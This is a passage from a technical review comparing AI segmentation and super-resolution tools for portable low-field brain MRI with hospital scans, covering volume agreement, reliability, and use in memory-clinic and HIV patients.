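where X is the artificial input, f(X) the network's output and Y the real scan. The first term sums the brightness differences over all voxels, and the Dice score compares the second network's segmentation of f(X) with the true labels. In 435 hospital scans, adding the second term raised the correlation with reference volumes from 0.40 to 0.47 for the pallidum and from 0.79 to 0.83 for the cortex. It also rewards images in which every structure has a border that software can find. A crisp border in the output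 is therefore weak evidence that the portable scan showed one.

### SynthSeg and direct segmentation

*SynthSeg* (Billot, Greve and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same generator but trains the network to return the label map instead of a scan, so training needs no real images. The network was trained on 1,020 label maps. Experts drew 20 of them by hand, and software produced the rest from scans of young adults and of older people, some with Alzheimer's disease.

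The network segmented high-field scans well. On T1-weighted scans with 1 mm voxels, it reached a Dice score of 0.88, against 0.91 for networks trained on real scans of that kind. It could also segment contrasts that those networks could not, and its score fell by only 0.038 on average when the slice spacing rose from 1 to 7 mm. Retraining the network for each test set, on artificial images restricted to that set's contrast and resolution, lowered the score by 0.026. This is good evidence for randomising the training images beyond what is realistic, at least for high-field scans.

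However, SynthSeg failed on portable scans in the 2022 study and did poorly on those of Yeow and colleagues' volunteers. *PhyMRI-SR* (2026) also reports incomplete and unreliable SynthSeg output at 64 mT, and attributes this to the low signal-to-noise ratio. It instead uses a separate network, trained on portable slices paired with high-field segmentations, to label only grey matter, white matter and fluid.

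The order of steps in SynthSeg's generator may explain part of the failure. The generator adds noise at 1 mm resolution and then blurs the image, which removes more than half of the random noise for a 5 mm slice. It also coarsens the image in only one direction. The network therefore trains on thick slices that are fairly clean and sharp within the slice, whereas a Swoop scan has thick slices that are noisy and coarse within the slice. Random training images help only if their range includes the real scan. *Robust Segmentation of Brain MRI in the Wild with Hierarchical CNNs* (2022) later divided the task between networks trained separately on random images, to handle uncurated hospital scans, but its generator also blurs after drawing the brightness values.

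### Volumes without fine detail

A 5 mm slice is too thick to show the fine folds of the hippocampus, yet the synthetic images gave a correlation of 0.85 for its volume. There are two explanations, with different consequences for patients.

Averaging the signal within a voxel destroys detail but preserves volume. Suppose pure grey matter has a brightness of 100 and pure white matter 200. A voxel on the border with a brightness of 140 is then 60% grey matter. The scan does not show where in the voxel the border runs, but that isn't needed to calculate volume. Noise makes each estimate poor, but a 4 ml hippocampus covers about 300 Swoop voxels, and many of the errors cancel. A volume obtained this way reflects the patient's own anatomy.

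The other explanation is the network's prior, which is what it learned about typical brain shape from the brains in its training data. The hippocampus and amygdala are both grey matter, so brightness gives little indication of the border where they touch. The network can still place that border where it usually lies.

A simple model shows what a prior does to volumes. Let true hippocampal volumes have mean m and variance s², and let a portable scan give a volume y with random error of variance e². The estimate with the smallest average squared error is

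m + w(y − m), where w = s² / (s² + e²).

Noisier scans make w smaller and move each estimate closer to the population mean. The correlation between estimates and true volumes is √w, so an r of 0.85 corresponds to a w of 0.72. A patient whose hippocampus is 1 ml smaller than average would then appear, on average, only 0.72 ml smaller, and this underestimate is not apparent from the correlation.

SynthSR seems to shrink differences between groups less than this model predicts. Iglesias, Billot and colleagues (2023) compared 50 people with Alzheimer's disease and 50 controls, using high-field FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices in which the hippocampus often appeared in only two to four slices. Hippocampal volumes from SynthSR's synthetic scans had a correlation of r = 0.83 with those from real T1-weighted scans, so the model would predict a loss of about 31% of the difference between the groups. The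 difference between medians actually shrank by 11%, from 543 mm³ to 481 mm³. A randomly chosen control had a larger hippocampus than a randomly chosen patient 76% of the time on the synthetic scans and 81% of the time on the real ones.

SynthSeg did similarly well without an intermediate image. Billot and colleagues used it on FLAIR scans with 5 mm slices and found that hippocampal volume differed between patients and controls by 1.24 standard deviations, close to the 1.38 from FreeSurfer on 1 mm scans. With SAMSEG, which does not model the mixing of tissues within a voxel, the difference was only 0.53.

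These tests somewhat favoured the prior, because both training sets included people with Alzheimer's disease. Billot and colleagues also tested the effect of less varied training shapes. They segmented scans of the 30 older people with the largest ventricles relative to head size, using one version of SynthSeg trained on all 1,020 label maps and another trained on only the 20 hand-drawn maps. The version trained on more varied brains scored 0.047 higher, although both were trained with random warping. A network can therefore measure an abnormal brain well if its training included similar shapes, but randomly stretching normal brains does not fully replace such examples.

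Slice thickness gives another indication of how much the network can recover. The 2023 study grouped 435 high-field hospital scans by slice spacing:

| Slice spacing | Ventricles (r) | Cortex (r) | Hippocampus (r) | Pallidum (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 mm | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 4 to 6 mm | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| More than 6 mm | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.27 |

The hippocampus column falls steeply, while the values for large structures hardly change, which suggests that the prior cannot replace missing measurements. The table also gives some reason to doubt the portable result of 0.85 for the hippocampus. Single high-field scans with a spacing of 4 to 6 mm gave 0.69, and it would be surprising if noisier portable scans with 5 mm slices really did better. The comparison is rough, because the portable network had two scans per patient and the segmentation software and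 patients differed. But 0.69 lies well inside the portable study's confidence interval, and I would expect a larger sample of similar patients to give a value closer to 0.69.

### Strokes and displaced tissue

The 2022 study gives no volumes for patients with mass effect because the group excluded all five. Such patients are common in critical care units, where Hyperfine found its first customers. The results apply to brains with roughly normal anatomy. The study included two patients with stroke lesions, which is too few to extend the results to abnormal anatomy.

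For those two patients, the group also mapped how much each voxel's brightness in the original portable scan differed from its expected value, and the strokes stood out. This is a sensible use of a prior, since it draws attention to where the patient differs from expectation, but two known strokes can't show how often the maps would miss a lesion or mark healthy tissue.

The general version of SynthSR deliberately replaces lesions with normal-looking tissue, because FreeSurfer and similar programs often fail on a brain with a large stroke or tumour but can segment the filled image. Iglesias, Billot and colleagues trained the network to do this by adding artificial lesions to the input and keeping the target scans free of them. A physician who read one of the resulting images as a real scan could miss a stroke, and the researchers state that the images are not for clinical diagnosis.

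SynthSR can also add false tissue outside the lesion. In one patient with a large stroke, it filled the damaged area with white matter and cortex but also put grey matter in the neighbouring ventricle, which contains only fluid. The paper calls this hallucination.

Some real damage is still measurable after the filling. In 598 people whose strokes lay mostly on one side, the thalamus on that side measured 16% smaller than the other, and larger strokes went with smaller volumes. That fits what other studies of stroke have found. However, nobody independently measured how much thalamus each person had left, so nobody can tell from these data whether the true difference is larger than 16%.

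Iglesias told Physics World that SynthSR worked well with healthy brains, atrophy and small lesions, and that his group was still working on larger strokes and tumours. In an editorial quoted in AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm generates 'super-resolution' MR images*, Ertl-Wagner and Wagner asked for larger studies with varied diseases, to make sure abnormal findings are not "filtered away or artificially created".

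### What has replaced LF-SynthSR

Iglesias keeps the 2022 network available only so that researchers can reproduce old results, according to *SynthSR*, the tool's online manual. That network required both a T1- and a T2-weighted scan, and errors in aligning the two caused problems. Its replacement takes a single low-field scan of any contrast and was trained on artificial images with lower resolution, more noise and stronger signal loss than those used for the general model. Users with several scans of a patient should process each one separately and average the volumes. In the 2023 hospital data, taking the median across a patient's scans raised the correlation for the hippocampus from 0.76 to 0.89.

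*SuperSynth*, a newer tool from the same FreeSurfer family, combines the two approaches in a single network. It segments the brain and its white matter lesions, and also synthesises T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR images with 1 mm voxels. It accepts low-field scans and, unlike SynthSR, does not fill in lesions. This removes one deliberate source of invented detail, but a lesion too faint for the portable scan to record will still be missing from the output. The tool also predicts the Dice score of its own segmentation, so users can find likely failures without a reference scan. In a FreeSurfer mailing list reply titled *SuperSynth*, Jackson (2026) says the tool entered development builds in August 2025 and was released with FreeSurfer 8.2.0.

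Other groups have extended the approach to harder measurements. Gopinath, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the folded surface of the cortex from low-field scans, and *Detecting patterns of atrophy in cognitively impaired individuals using portable, low-field MRI* applies WMH-SynthSeg, a relative of SynthSeg, to patients with memory problems. *You Cannot Recover What Was Never Measured* (2026) examines how much of the detail in enhanced images is supported by the portable scan. Later studies have also used larger samples, mostly of healthy volunteers, including 70 people aged 9 to 26 in *Bridging the gap* and 92 adults in *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes measured in ultra-low-field MRI*.

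## Volunteers scanned at both field strengths: how well brain volumes agree

Eleven patients are too few to show how closely brain volumes from a portable scanner match those from a hospital scanner. Four groups have since scanned larger numbers of healthy volunteers on both kinds of machine, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Two groups segmented the portable scans without first synthesising a high-field image and reported good agreement. The other two found that the volumes were far off unless a neural network enhanced the scans first.

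### Two portable scanners and one 3 T scanner

For *Ultra-low-field brain MRI morphometry*, Váša and colleagues at King's College London scanned 23 healthy adults aged 20 to 69. Each volunteer had a 3 T scan and, straight afterwards, an hour in a Swoop. Within 36 days, they had another hour in a second Swoop at a different site, with the same hardware and software. The researchers labelled 98 structures in every scan with SynthSeg+, a later version of SynthSeg designed to handle low-quality images.

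This design tests reliability and accuracy separately. Reliability is how well the two portable scanners agree with each other, and accuracy is how well they agree with the 3 T scanner. The group measured reliability with the consistency version of the ICC, which ignores any constant offset between the two Swoops. For accuracy it used the correlation r and Lin's concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

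CCC = 2rσ_pσ_h / (σ_p² + σ_h² + (μ_p − μ_h)²),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the volumes on the portable (p) and high-field (h) scanners. If both scanners give the same mean and spread, the CCC equals r. An offset lowers it. For five people whose portable volumes are all 20% too large, as in the invented example earlier, r is 1 but the CCC is only about 0.8.

The table gives medians across the 98 structures, with ranges where three single-plane scans share a row.

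| Portable scan | ICC between Swoops | r with 3 T | CCC with 3 T | Dice with 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2-weighted, three planes combined | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| T2-weighted, 2.2 mm isotropic | – | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| T2-weighted, one plane, 5 mm slices | 0.92–0.95 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.76–0.79 | 0.59–0.67 |
| T1-weighted, three planes combined | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| T1-weighted, 2.3 mm isotropic | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
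| T1-weighted, one plane, 5 mm slices | 0.91–0.93 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.53–0.61 | 0.56–0.61 |

Volumes from the combined T1-weighted scans were reliable but inaccurate, with an ICC of 0.96, an r of 0.93 and a CCC of only 0.60. If volumes vary equally on both machines, the gap between r and the CCC corresponds to an offset of about one standard deviation of the normal variation between people. For the combined T2-weighted scans, the offset is about a third of a standard deviation. Both offsets are rough estimates, since the median r and median CCC may come from different brain structures.

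On the combined T2-weighted scans, the cortex measured 1.5% too small and the white matter 4.4% too small, while fluid measured 24.6% too large. Errors in single structures ranged from −25.7% to +28.0%, so some were much larger than the average.

Volumes of larger structures generally agreed better, but size alone doesn't predict which volumes are trustworthy. The lowest correlation was 0.71, for the right amygdala, which is small and borders on similar tissue. The lowest CCC was 0.30, for the fluid outside the brain. That fluid has a large total volume but lies in thin layers between the folds, where a 5 mm slice mixes it with cortex.

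Váša and colleagues also looked for the person whose anatomy was most unusual for their age and sex. It was the same 58-year-old man on all three scanners, because of the same structure. The portable scans also showed the expected shrinkage with age, but the effect was weaker than at 3 T.

### Why combining three planes worked best

A thick-slice scan records fine detail in two directions and coarse detail in the third. A scan with 1.5 mm isotropic voxels fills a cube in k-space, and a scan with voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 5 mm fills 1.5/5 of that cube, or 30%. Combining three such scans in perpendicular planes fills 1 − 0.7³, or 66%. The missing 34% is in the corners of the cube, which hold fine detail running diagonally to all three planes, so the combined image is less sharp than its nominal 1.5 mm resolution suggests.

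The three scans also take three times as long as one. All three record the centre of k-space, which holds the coarse detail, so averaging them lowers the noise there by a factor of about 1.7. The King's study didn't compare the combination with an average of three isotropic scans, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the extra planes and how much from the extra scan time.

Hsu, Marchetto and colleagues (2025) at New York University also found that combined T2-weighted scans did best, in *Morphological Brain Analysis Using Ultra Low‐Field MRI*. They scanned 60 healthy adults aged 22 to 75 on a Swoop in three planes and called the combined image a TomoBrain. They had high-field scans for 33 of these adults, mostly at 3 T and up to a year old, and usable repeat scans of 20 people on the same Swoop. For comparison, they used repeat 3 T scans of 45 other people from the Human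 Connectome Project, a public collection. The table shows the T2-weighted results, with rescan variation as a percentage of the volume.

| Structure | r with high field | Average error | Rescan variation, 64 mT | Rescan variation, 3 T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey matter | 0.95 | −3% | 0.79% | 0.41% |
| White matter | 0.95 | – | 0.60% | 0.34% |
| Hippocampus | 0.83 | −6% | 3.04% | 0.74% |
| Lateral ventricles | 0.98 | +16% | 2.97% | 2.76% |

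Part of the error comes from voxel size. When the group reduced the high-field scans to 1.5 mm voxels before segmenting them, the CCC for the hippocampus rose from 0.63 to 0.72. The remaining disagreement may come from tissue contrast, distortion or noise. Hsu and colleagues also tried to fill in the missing corners of k-space mathematically, but this made no significant difference.

The coronal scan, whose slices run parallel to the face, gave the best single-plane results in New York and tended to do so in London. Adding a sagittal scan, whose slices run parallel to the side of the head, made measurements of grey matter, white matter and the hippocampus nearly as accurate as those from all three planes. The two scans together took about 12 minutes, compared with 18 for all three. Hsu and colleagues recommend starting with the coronal scan in case the session is cut short.

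Newer software may largely remove the advantage of T2-weighted over T1-weighted scans. Váša and colleagues suspect that the advantage came from the old T1-weighted sequence, which left some signal in fluid and produced dark gaps where tissues meet. The sequence's timing may explain both effects. It inverts the magnetisation, waits for it to partly recover, and then records the signal. Hsu and colleagues list a wait of 300 ms and a repetition time of 1,500 ms for scanner software of that period. With T1 values measured at or near 64 mT, grey matter would by then have recovered to about +12% of its full signal, while fluid would still be inverted, at about −15%. The two signals cancel in a voxel containing roughly half of each, so it looks black.

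Software that expects fluid to be dark may label these border voxels as fluid. The ventricles would then measure too large and the surrounding tissue too small in nearly everyone, which would lower the CCC but hardly affect r. Hyperfine has since changed the timing. In *Reproducibility of Volumetric Analysis using Ultra-Low-Field Portable Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Stockbridge, Wang and colleagues (2026) list a wait of 336 ms and a repetition time of 880 ms for software version 9.0.0. With those values, the fluid signal is close to zero and the cancellation mostly disappears.

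### Less encouraging results from Boston and Melbourne

The Boston study, *Bridging the gap*, came first, in 2024. Cooper and colleagues scanned 70 people aged 9 to 26 on a Swoop and at 3 T, then processed both sets of scans with FreeSurfer. They tried FreeSurfer on one pair of T1- and T2-weighted axial scans (slices running across the head), on an average of six pairs in three planes, and on the single pair after enhancement with SynthSR.

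| Measure | r, single pair | r, six pairs averaged | r, single pair with SynthSR | Average error, single pair | Average error with SynthSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intracranial volume | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.85 | −10% | +1% |
| Total brain volume | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.97 | −37% | −9% |
| Cortical volume | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.86 | −46% | −19% |
| White matter volume | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.92 | −34% | +2% |
| Cortical surface area | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.90 | −46% | 0% |
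| Cortical thickness | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.14 | +1% | −13% |

FreeSurfer missed nearly half of the cortex on the single pairs. Surface area still had an ICC of 0.71, which Cooper and colleagues class as moderate. This must be the consistency version of the ICC, because a 46% error would bring an absolute-agreement ICC close to zero.

Average cortical thickness on the portable scan was within 1% of the 3 T value, but the correlation between the two was about zero, so the portable scan didn't show whose cortex was thicker. SynthSR didn't fix this. The cortex is thinner than one slice, and its thickness differs between people by a fraction of a millimetre.

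Combining planes helped much less in Boston than in London or New York. It slightly improved the correlations for white matter and total brain volume, but significantly worsened those for surface area and intracranial volume. With SynthSR, six pairs were no better than one for the whole-brain measures. Differences in software probably explain much of this. Cooper and colleagues aligned each scan once to the axial image, whereas the other two groups used a program that repeatedly refines the alignment. Averaging slightly misaligned scans blurs the border between grey and white matter, which FreeSurfer has to trace.

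In *AI improves consistency in regional brain volumes measured in ultra-low-field MRI* (2025), Islam and colleagues at Monash University in Melbourne ran newer segmentation software, SynthSeg+, on T1-weighted Swoop scans of 50 healthy volunteers. They used only one thick-slice scan per person. The hippocampus measured 15.8% too small and the lateral ventricles 54% too large. Both errors were in the same direction as in the New York study but much larger.

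The group then tested two enhancement networks. SynthSR reduced many of the errors but overcorrected the hippocampus, making it 7% too large, and left the ventricles 55% too large. LoHiResGAN, which the group had trained on pairs of portable and 3 T scans, left errors of no more than 1.5% in the hippocampus and 0.2% in the ventricles.

LoHiResGAN had an advantage because it was trained on paired scans of the other 42 volunteers, taken on the same two machines. It could learn the average offset between them, while SynthSR had no such examples. LoHiResGAN's white matter results are also surprisingly good. It overestimated volume by 1.1%, with an effect size of about 3. If that effect size is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, as is usual for paired scans, the differences varied by only about 0.36% from person to person. Two 3 T scans of the same person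 vary by about 0.48%, judging by the rescans in New York's comparison data. An enhanced portable scan shouldn't predict a 3 T volume better than a second 3 T scan does, so these figures need confirmation at another site.

### Whether direct segmentation works

Whether direct segmentation works depends on the software, the scan and the criterion for success. Iglesias (2022), a study of eleven patients, is included for comparison.

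| Study | Software | Portable scan | r with high field | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iglesias | FreeSurfer, early SynthSeg | One plane | Nothing usable | – |
| Cooper | FreeSurfer | T1- and T2-weighted, one plane | 0.32 to 0.82 for whole-brain volumes | −10% to −46% |
| Islam | SynthSeg+ | T1-weighted, one plane | – | Hippocampus −16%, lateral ventricles +54% |
| Váša | SynthSeg+ | T1-weighted, one plane | 0.88 to 0.89 (medians) | CCC of only 0.53 to 0.61 |
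| Váša | SynthSeg+ | T2-weighted, three planes | 0.94 (median) | −1.6% (median) |
| Hsu | SynthSeg+ | T2-weighted, three planes | 0.83 to 0.98 | Hippocampus −6%, lateral ventricles +16% |

FreeSurfer is a poor choice for raw portable scans. SynthSeg+ ranks healthy adults by brain volume fairly well even from a single thick-slice scan, but the volumes can be far off, especially with the older T1-weighted sequence. Combining three T2-weighted scans removes much of that bias. The London and Melbourne results therefore agree where their scans were similar. London's main figures come from a better scan, and Melbourne based its conclusion on the size of the bias, which a correlation doesn't measure.

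The New York study also tested direct segmentation. The paper describes segmenting the combined images with SynthSeg+ alone, although a summary from the group's own research centre, CAI2R's *Ultra-Low-Field MRI and AI Tools Yield Accurate Brain Volumes, If You ‘TomoBrain’*, lists SynthSR among the tools.

The London, New York and Melbourne studies used SynthSeg+ to measure both the low-field volumes and the high-field reference volumes, so shared errors may inflate the agreement. None of these studies had outlines drawn by experts to check against. Segmenting the low-field scans directly avoids a synthetic image, but SynthSeg+ still relies on what it learned about typical brain shape. The volunteers were healthy and could lie still, which many patients can't.

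### One person compared with a norm, and the same person rescanned

Suppose that, on 3 T scans, healthy people of a certain age have an average hippocampal volume of 8.0 ml, both sides together, with a standard deviation of 0.8 ml. These norms are invented, but the errors below are the ones Hsu and colleagues found for combined T2-weighted scans.

For a person with a hippocampal volume of 8.0 ml, the Swoop would on average measure 7.5 ml, which is 6% too small. That is 0.6 standard deviations below the norm, so a person with an average hippocampus would appear to be at the 27th percentile. If a clinic flags everyone below the 5th percentile (6.7 ml), this bias alone raises the share of healthy people it flags from 5% to about 13%.

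The clinic could correct the bias by dividing every portable volume by 0.94, but the scatter would remain. With a correlation of 0.83, the 3 T volumes of people with the same portable volume have a standard deviation of

0.8 × √(1 − 0.83²) = 0.45 ml.

A corrected reading of 8.0 ml is therefore compatible with a 3 T volume from about 7.1 to 8.9 ml, or from the 14th to the 86th percentile. This measurement can reveal a severely shrunken hippocampus but can't place one person precisely within the normal range. Much of the scatter would cancel out in a study comparing the averages of two large groups.

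When the same person is rescanned on the same Swoop, a constant bias cancels out, so detecting change depends on the rescan variation, which is 3.04% for the hippocampus. The difference between two scans varies by √2 times as much, or 4.3%, so two scans of an unchanged person would differ by less than 8.4% in 95% of cases. At 3 T the corresponding limit is 2.1%. If someone loses 2% of hippocampal volume a year, the loss takes about one year to exceed the limit at 3 T and more than four on the Swoop. Total grey matter is easier to track, with a limit of about 2.2% on the Swoop.

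A reliability coefficient can be high even when volumes vary between rescans, because it also depends on how much people differ from one another. On T1-weighted TomoBrains, rescan variation was 4.4% for the hippocampus and 3.6% for the lateral ventricles. The CCC between the two scans was 0.68 for the hippocampus but 0.99 for the ventricles, whose size varies far more from person to person. Percentage rescan variation is therefore more useful than an ICC or CCC for following a patient.

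In a newer reliability study, Stockbridge and colleagues scanned 20 healthy adults twice within a week, ten with software version 8.8.1 and ten with 9.0.0, and segmented single-plane scans with SynthSeg. With version 9.0.0, ICCs for large structures were between 0.946 and nearly 1, about as high as in repeat 3 T scans of other people. Hippocampal ICCs ranged from 0.79 to 0.95, depending on the side and the type of scan. If hippocampal volume varies by 10% between people, as in the example, these ICCs correspond to a rescan variation of about 2 to 5%, in line with the New York figure.

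The bias cancels out in comparisons over time only if it stays the same. Stockbridge and colleagues scanned two people before and after the upgrade to software version 9.0.0. Most of their brain structures measured smaller afterwards, and the shift was consistently larger than the differences between repeat scans on the same version. A patient scanned before and after such an upgrade could therefore appear to have lost brain tissue when nothing had changed. Two people are too few to calculate a correction, so the group advises using one software version when following someone over time.

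## Memory clinics: hippocampal volume and white matter damage

Memory-clinic patients are harder to measure than the healthy volunteers in London, New York, Boston and Melbourne. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the hippocampus and widens the ventricles. Many patients also have white matter lesions, patches of damage that look bright on FLAIR scans and often come from diseased small blood vessels. In *The potential of low-field MRI for global dementia care*, Evans, Harper and colleagues (2026) expect dementia to increase most in low- and middle-income countries, where access to diagnostic equipment is poorest. This is a practical reason to measure hippocampal volume and white matter damage with portable scanners. Most of the evidence so far comes from Massachusetts General Hospital and its partners at Yale.

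### Cubes against thick slices

In *Portable, low-field magnetic resonance imaging for evaluation of Alzheimer's disease*, Sorby-Adams, Guo and colleagues (2024) first scanned 20 healthy volunteers on a Swoop and at 3 T. They enhanced the portable scans with LF-SynthSR and segmented them with SynthSeg. With the original LF-SynthSR, which needs both a T1- and a T2-weighted scan, hippocampal volumes typically differed from the 3 T volumes by 7.1%. The newer version, which needs only one scan, reduced the difference to 3.3% with T1-weighted scans and 2.3% with T2-weighted ones. These percentages are absolute differences divided by the average of the two volumes, so they don't show whether the portable scans overestimated or underestimated hippocampal volume.

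The group then compared the standard axial scan, which has 5 mm slices, to custom scans with cubic voxels measuring 2, 3 or 4 mm per side. Cubic voxels of 3 mm or less gave significantly higher Dice scores for the hippocampus. When ten volunteers returned for a second session, the 3 mm voxels also gave better overlap between the two sessions than thick slices did.

The shape of the hippocampus probably explains this. It is a few centimetres long but only about one centimetre high, so two or three 5 mm axial slices cover its height, and many voxels along its upper and lower surfaces also contain neighbouring tissue. If the patient lies a few millimetres higher at the next visit, the mixture in those voxels changes. A 3 mm cubic voxel divides the height more finely. Its volume is 27 mm³, about twice that of the standard 12.8 mm³ voxel, so it loses detail within the slice but gains signal.

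Sorby-Adams and colleagues conclude that isotropic scans give more accurate volumes. Their results show a clearer benefit for locating the hippocampus than for measuring its volume, because the typical volume error was below 5% at every resolution, including thick slices. A clinic that only needs the volume may therefore gain less from isotropic scans than the Dice scores suggest.

### One network for anatomy and lesions

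SynthSeg has no label for white matter lesions, so Laso, Cerri and colleagues built WMH-SynthSeg (*Quantifying white matter hyperintensity and brain volumes*, 2023), a single network that labels both the lesions and 36 brain regions. "WMH" stands for white matter hyperintensity, the usual name for a lesion that looks bright on FLAIR. Like SynthSeg, the network learns from artificial scans with random contrast and resolution, so it accepts any type of scan without retraining.

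Laso and colleagues changed the generator of these scans in several ways:

- Lesion brightness is only partly random. If white matter is bright in an artificial scan, as on a T1-weighted image, the lesions are darker than it. If white matter is dark, as on FLAIR, they are brighter.
- Noise and shading are twice as strong as in the SynthSR generator. As in SynthSeg's generator, the blurring still comes after the noise.
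- A quarter of the scans imitate the Swoop's standard voxels, and another quarter have voxels with random sides of 2 to 5 mm.
- The network also has to predict the shading and a clean T1-weighted image. These extra tasks make it more robust, and users discard both outputs.

The brightness rule mattered most for lesions, raising the Dice score from 0.54 to 0.62 on high-field FLAIR scans. Completely random contrasts had helped with anatomy, but a network trained on lesions of any brightness doesn't learn whether real lesions are brighter or darker than the tissue around them. The network still marks some lesions that aren't there. It marked an average of 0.95 ml of lesions on high-field scans of 20 healthy children and adolescents, who should have had none.

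Sorby-Adams and colleagues tested WMH-SynthSeg's lesion volumes in 23 people with vascular risk factors, such as high blood pressure, who had come to Yale's emergency department for other reasons. The software's volumes from portable and high-field scans correlated at 0.92. They correlated less well with volumes from experts' hand-drawn outlines, at 0.81 on the portable scans and 0.84 on the high-field ones. Since the software agreed with the experts only slightly better on high-field scans, most of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how people and software decide where a lesion ends.

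### Agreement in patients

The 2024 study then applied these tools to 54 memory-clinic patients. Thirty had mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline too slight to count as dementia, and 24 had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. Hippocampal volumes from the portable scans typically differed from the high-field ones by 2.8%, but for a quarter of the patients the difference was more than 7.3%. Some of the difference may reflect real change in the hippocampus, because the two scans were often months apart.

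In *Detecting patterns of atrophy in cognitively impaired individuals using portable, low-field MRI*, Farnan, Sorby-Adams and colleagues (2026) used WMH-SynthSeg on FLAIR scans alone. They studied 25 healthy volunteers (mean age 29), 22 people with vascular risk factors and cognitive impairment (mean age 64), 28 with MCI (mean age 72) and 22 with Alzheimer's dementia (mean age 71). The recruitment sites and dates match those of the 2024 study, so the two studies probably share most of their patients and the 2026 study isn't an independent replication.

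Sorby-Adams, Keo and colleagues (2025), in *Portable Low-Field Magnetic Resonance Imaging in People With Human Immunodeficiency Virus*, applied the same software to 30 people with HIV. Nine of them also had a high-field scan taken within a year of the portable one. The table compares agreement with high-field scans in all three studies. "Difference" means the typical absolute difference in volume.

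| Region | r, 54 memory patients | r, 97 people (2026) | Difference (2026) | r, 9 people with HIV | Difference (HIV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex | – | 0.92 | 3.2% | 0.99 | 0.9% |
| White matter | – | 0.91 | 1.3% | above 0.96 | 10.9% |
| Lateral ventricles | 0.99 | above 0.80 | – | 1.00 | below 5% |
| Hippocampus | 0.85 | 0.87 | – | above 0.87 | below 6% |
| Putamen | – | – | 10.1% | at least 0.70 | below 8% |
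| Pallidum | – | – | – | 0.70 | below 8% |
| White matter lesions | 0.82 | 0.88 | – | 0.89 | 13.5% |

The 2026 study's correlations include everyone from healthy people in their twenties to patients in their seventies, and this wide range raises r. Lesion volumes agreed much better than lesion positions, with Dice scores of only 0.52 in the 2026 study and 0.48 in the HIV study.

In the HIV study, white matter volumes differed by 10.9%, a large error, even though r was above 0.96. The same software gave a difference of only 1.3% in the 2026 study, and it isn't clear why. The HIV study also had only nine people, so the 95% confidence interval for the pallidum's r of 0.70 is wide, from about 0.07 to 0.93. The researchers excluded three further participants with HIV because their portable scans missed part of the temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus.

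As in the volunteer studies, the main comparisons used the same segmentation software at both field strengths. Results from two other centres are less favourable for the hippocampus. *Evaluating Volumetric and White Matter Hyperintensity Lesion Measures for Low-field MRI* (Shimony, Keefe and colleagues, 2025), from Washington University in St. Louis, compared WMH-SynthSeg on portable scans with FreeSurfer on 3 T scans. The patients were taking drugs that remove amyloid, the protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. The measurements agreed for large regions, but WMH-SynthSeg significantly underestimated hippocampal volume. Some of the authors work for Hyperfine.

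In London, Yeow and colleagues tested their own enhancement network on 11 people with MCI or Alzheimer's disease and found a correlation of 0.73 for hippocampal volume, with a confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.96. They take this as an early sign that enhancement preserves atrophy and doesn't shift volumes towards those of a healthy brain, although a correlation can't show whether such a shift occurred.

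### Group difference or diagnosis

Farnan and colleagues found that the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, putamen and nucleus accumbens were smaller in people with MCI or Alzheimer's dementia than in the vascular group, and the lateral and third ventricles were larger. The caudate and cerebellum were similar in volume in both groups. High-field scans gave similar results, so the pattern isn't just a product of the portable scanner. The Alzheimer's group had more white matter lesions than the vascular group, despite having fewer vascular risk factors. A clinic therefore couldn't conclude from a large lesion volume that a patient's problems are vascular.

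Farnan and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each volume separated the vascular group from the other two. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient from the vascular group has a more abnormal value than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. For most regions, the AUC was similar at both field strengths. After adjusting for age and sex, they found that each additional standard deviation of hippocampal volume was associated with 75% lower odds of being in a more severe group.

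If volumes follow normal distributions with equal spread, that reduction corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.8. A cutoff that caught 80% of the patients would then also flag about 36% of the vascular group. The groups differ clearly, but they overlap too much for hippocampal volume alone to diagnose one person.

Even the group difference is hard to interpret because of the comparison group. Farnan and colleagues report that cognitive tests showed impairment in this group, although *Portable, Low-field MRI for Alzheimer's Disease* (Kimberly, 2025), an abstract that appears to describe the same people from Yale, calls them "controls". Nobody tested them for amyloid, so some may have had early Alzheimer's disease. They also came from a different hospital than the patients, were scanned on an older version of the Swoop, and were seven or eight years younger.

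Age alone could have a large effect. According to the review *Novel insights into brain lipid metabolism in Alzheimer's disease*, the hippocampus shrinks by 1.41% a year in healthy older people, which adds up to about 10% in seven or eight years. The review puts the total deficit in MCI at 10 to 15%. Adjusting statistically for age helps, but is less reliable when the groups differ this much.

In the HIV study, Sorby-Adams and colleagues drew their two comparison groups from the same sources as Farnan and colleagues' vascular and MCI groups. After they adjusted for age and sex, hippocampal volume no longer differed significantly between people with MCI and either of the other groups, although the amygdala was still smaller in MCI. With about 25 people per group, a real hippocampal difference could have gone undetected, but the result suggests that the strong association in the 2026 study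 may depend mainly on patients who already had dementia.

The HIV study also found less white matter and a smaller caudate and putamen in people with HIV than in the vascular group. The caudate result fits earlier high-field research. The white matter result is less certain, because the error in that volume was 10.9% and the two groups were scanned on different versions of the scanner. If the error affected only the HIV group's scans, it could have caused some or all of the difference.

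### Measurement error and the size of the disease

According to the same review, hippocampal volume is 20 to 25% below normal in Alzheimer's dementia. This gap is much larger than the typical error of 2.8% in the 2024 study. A study comparing two groups' averages can detect it on portable scans if it uses the same scanner, software and type of scan for both groups.

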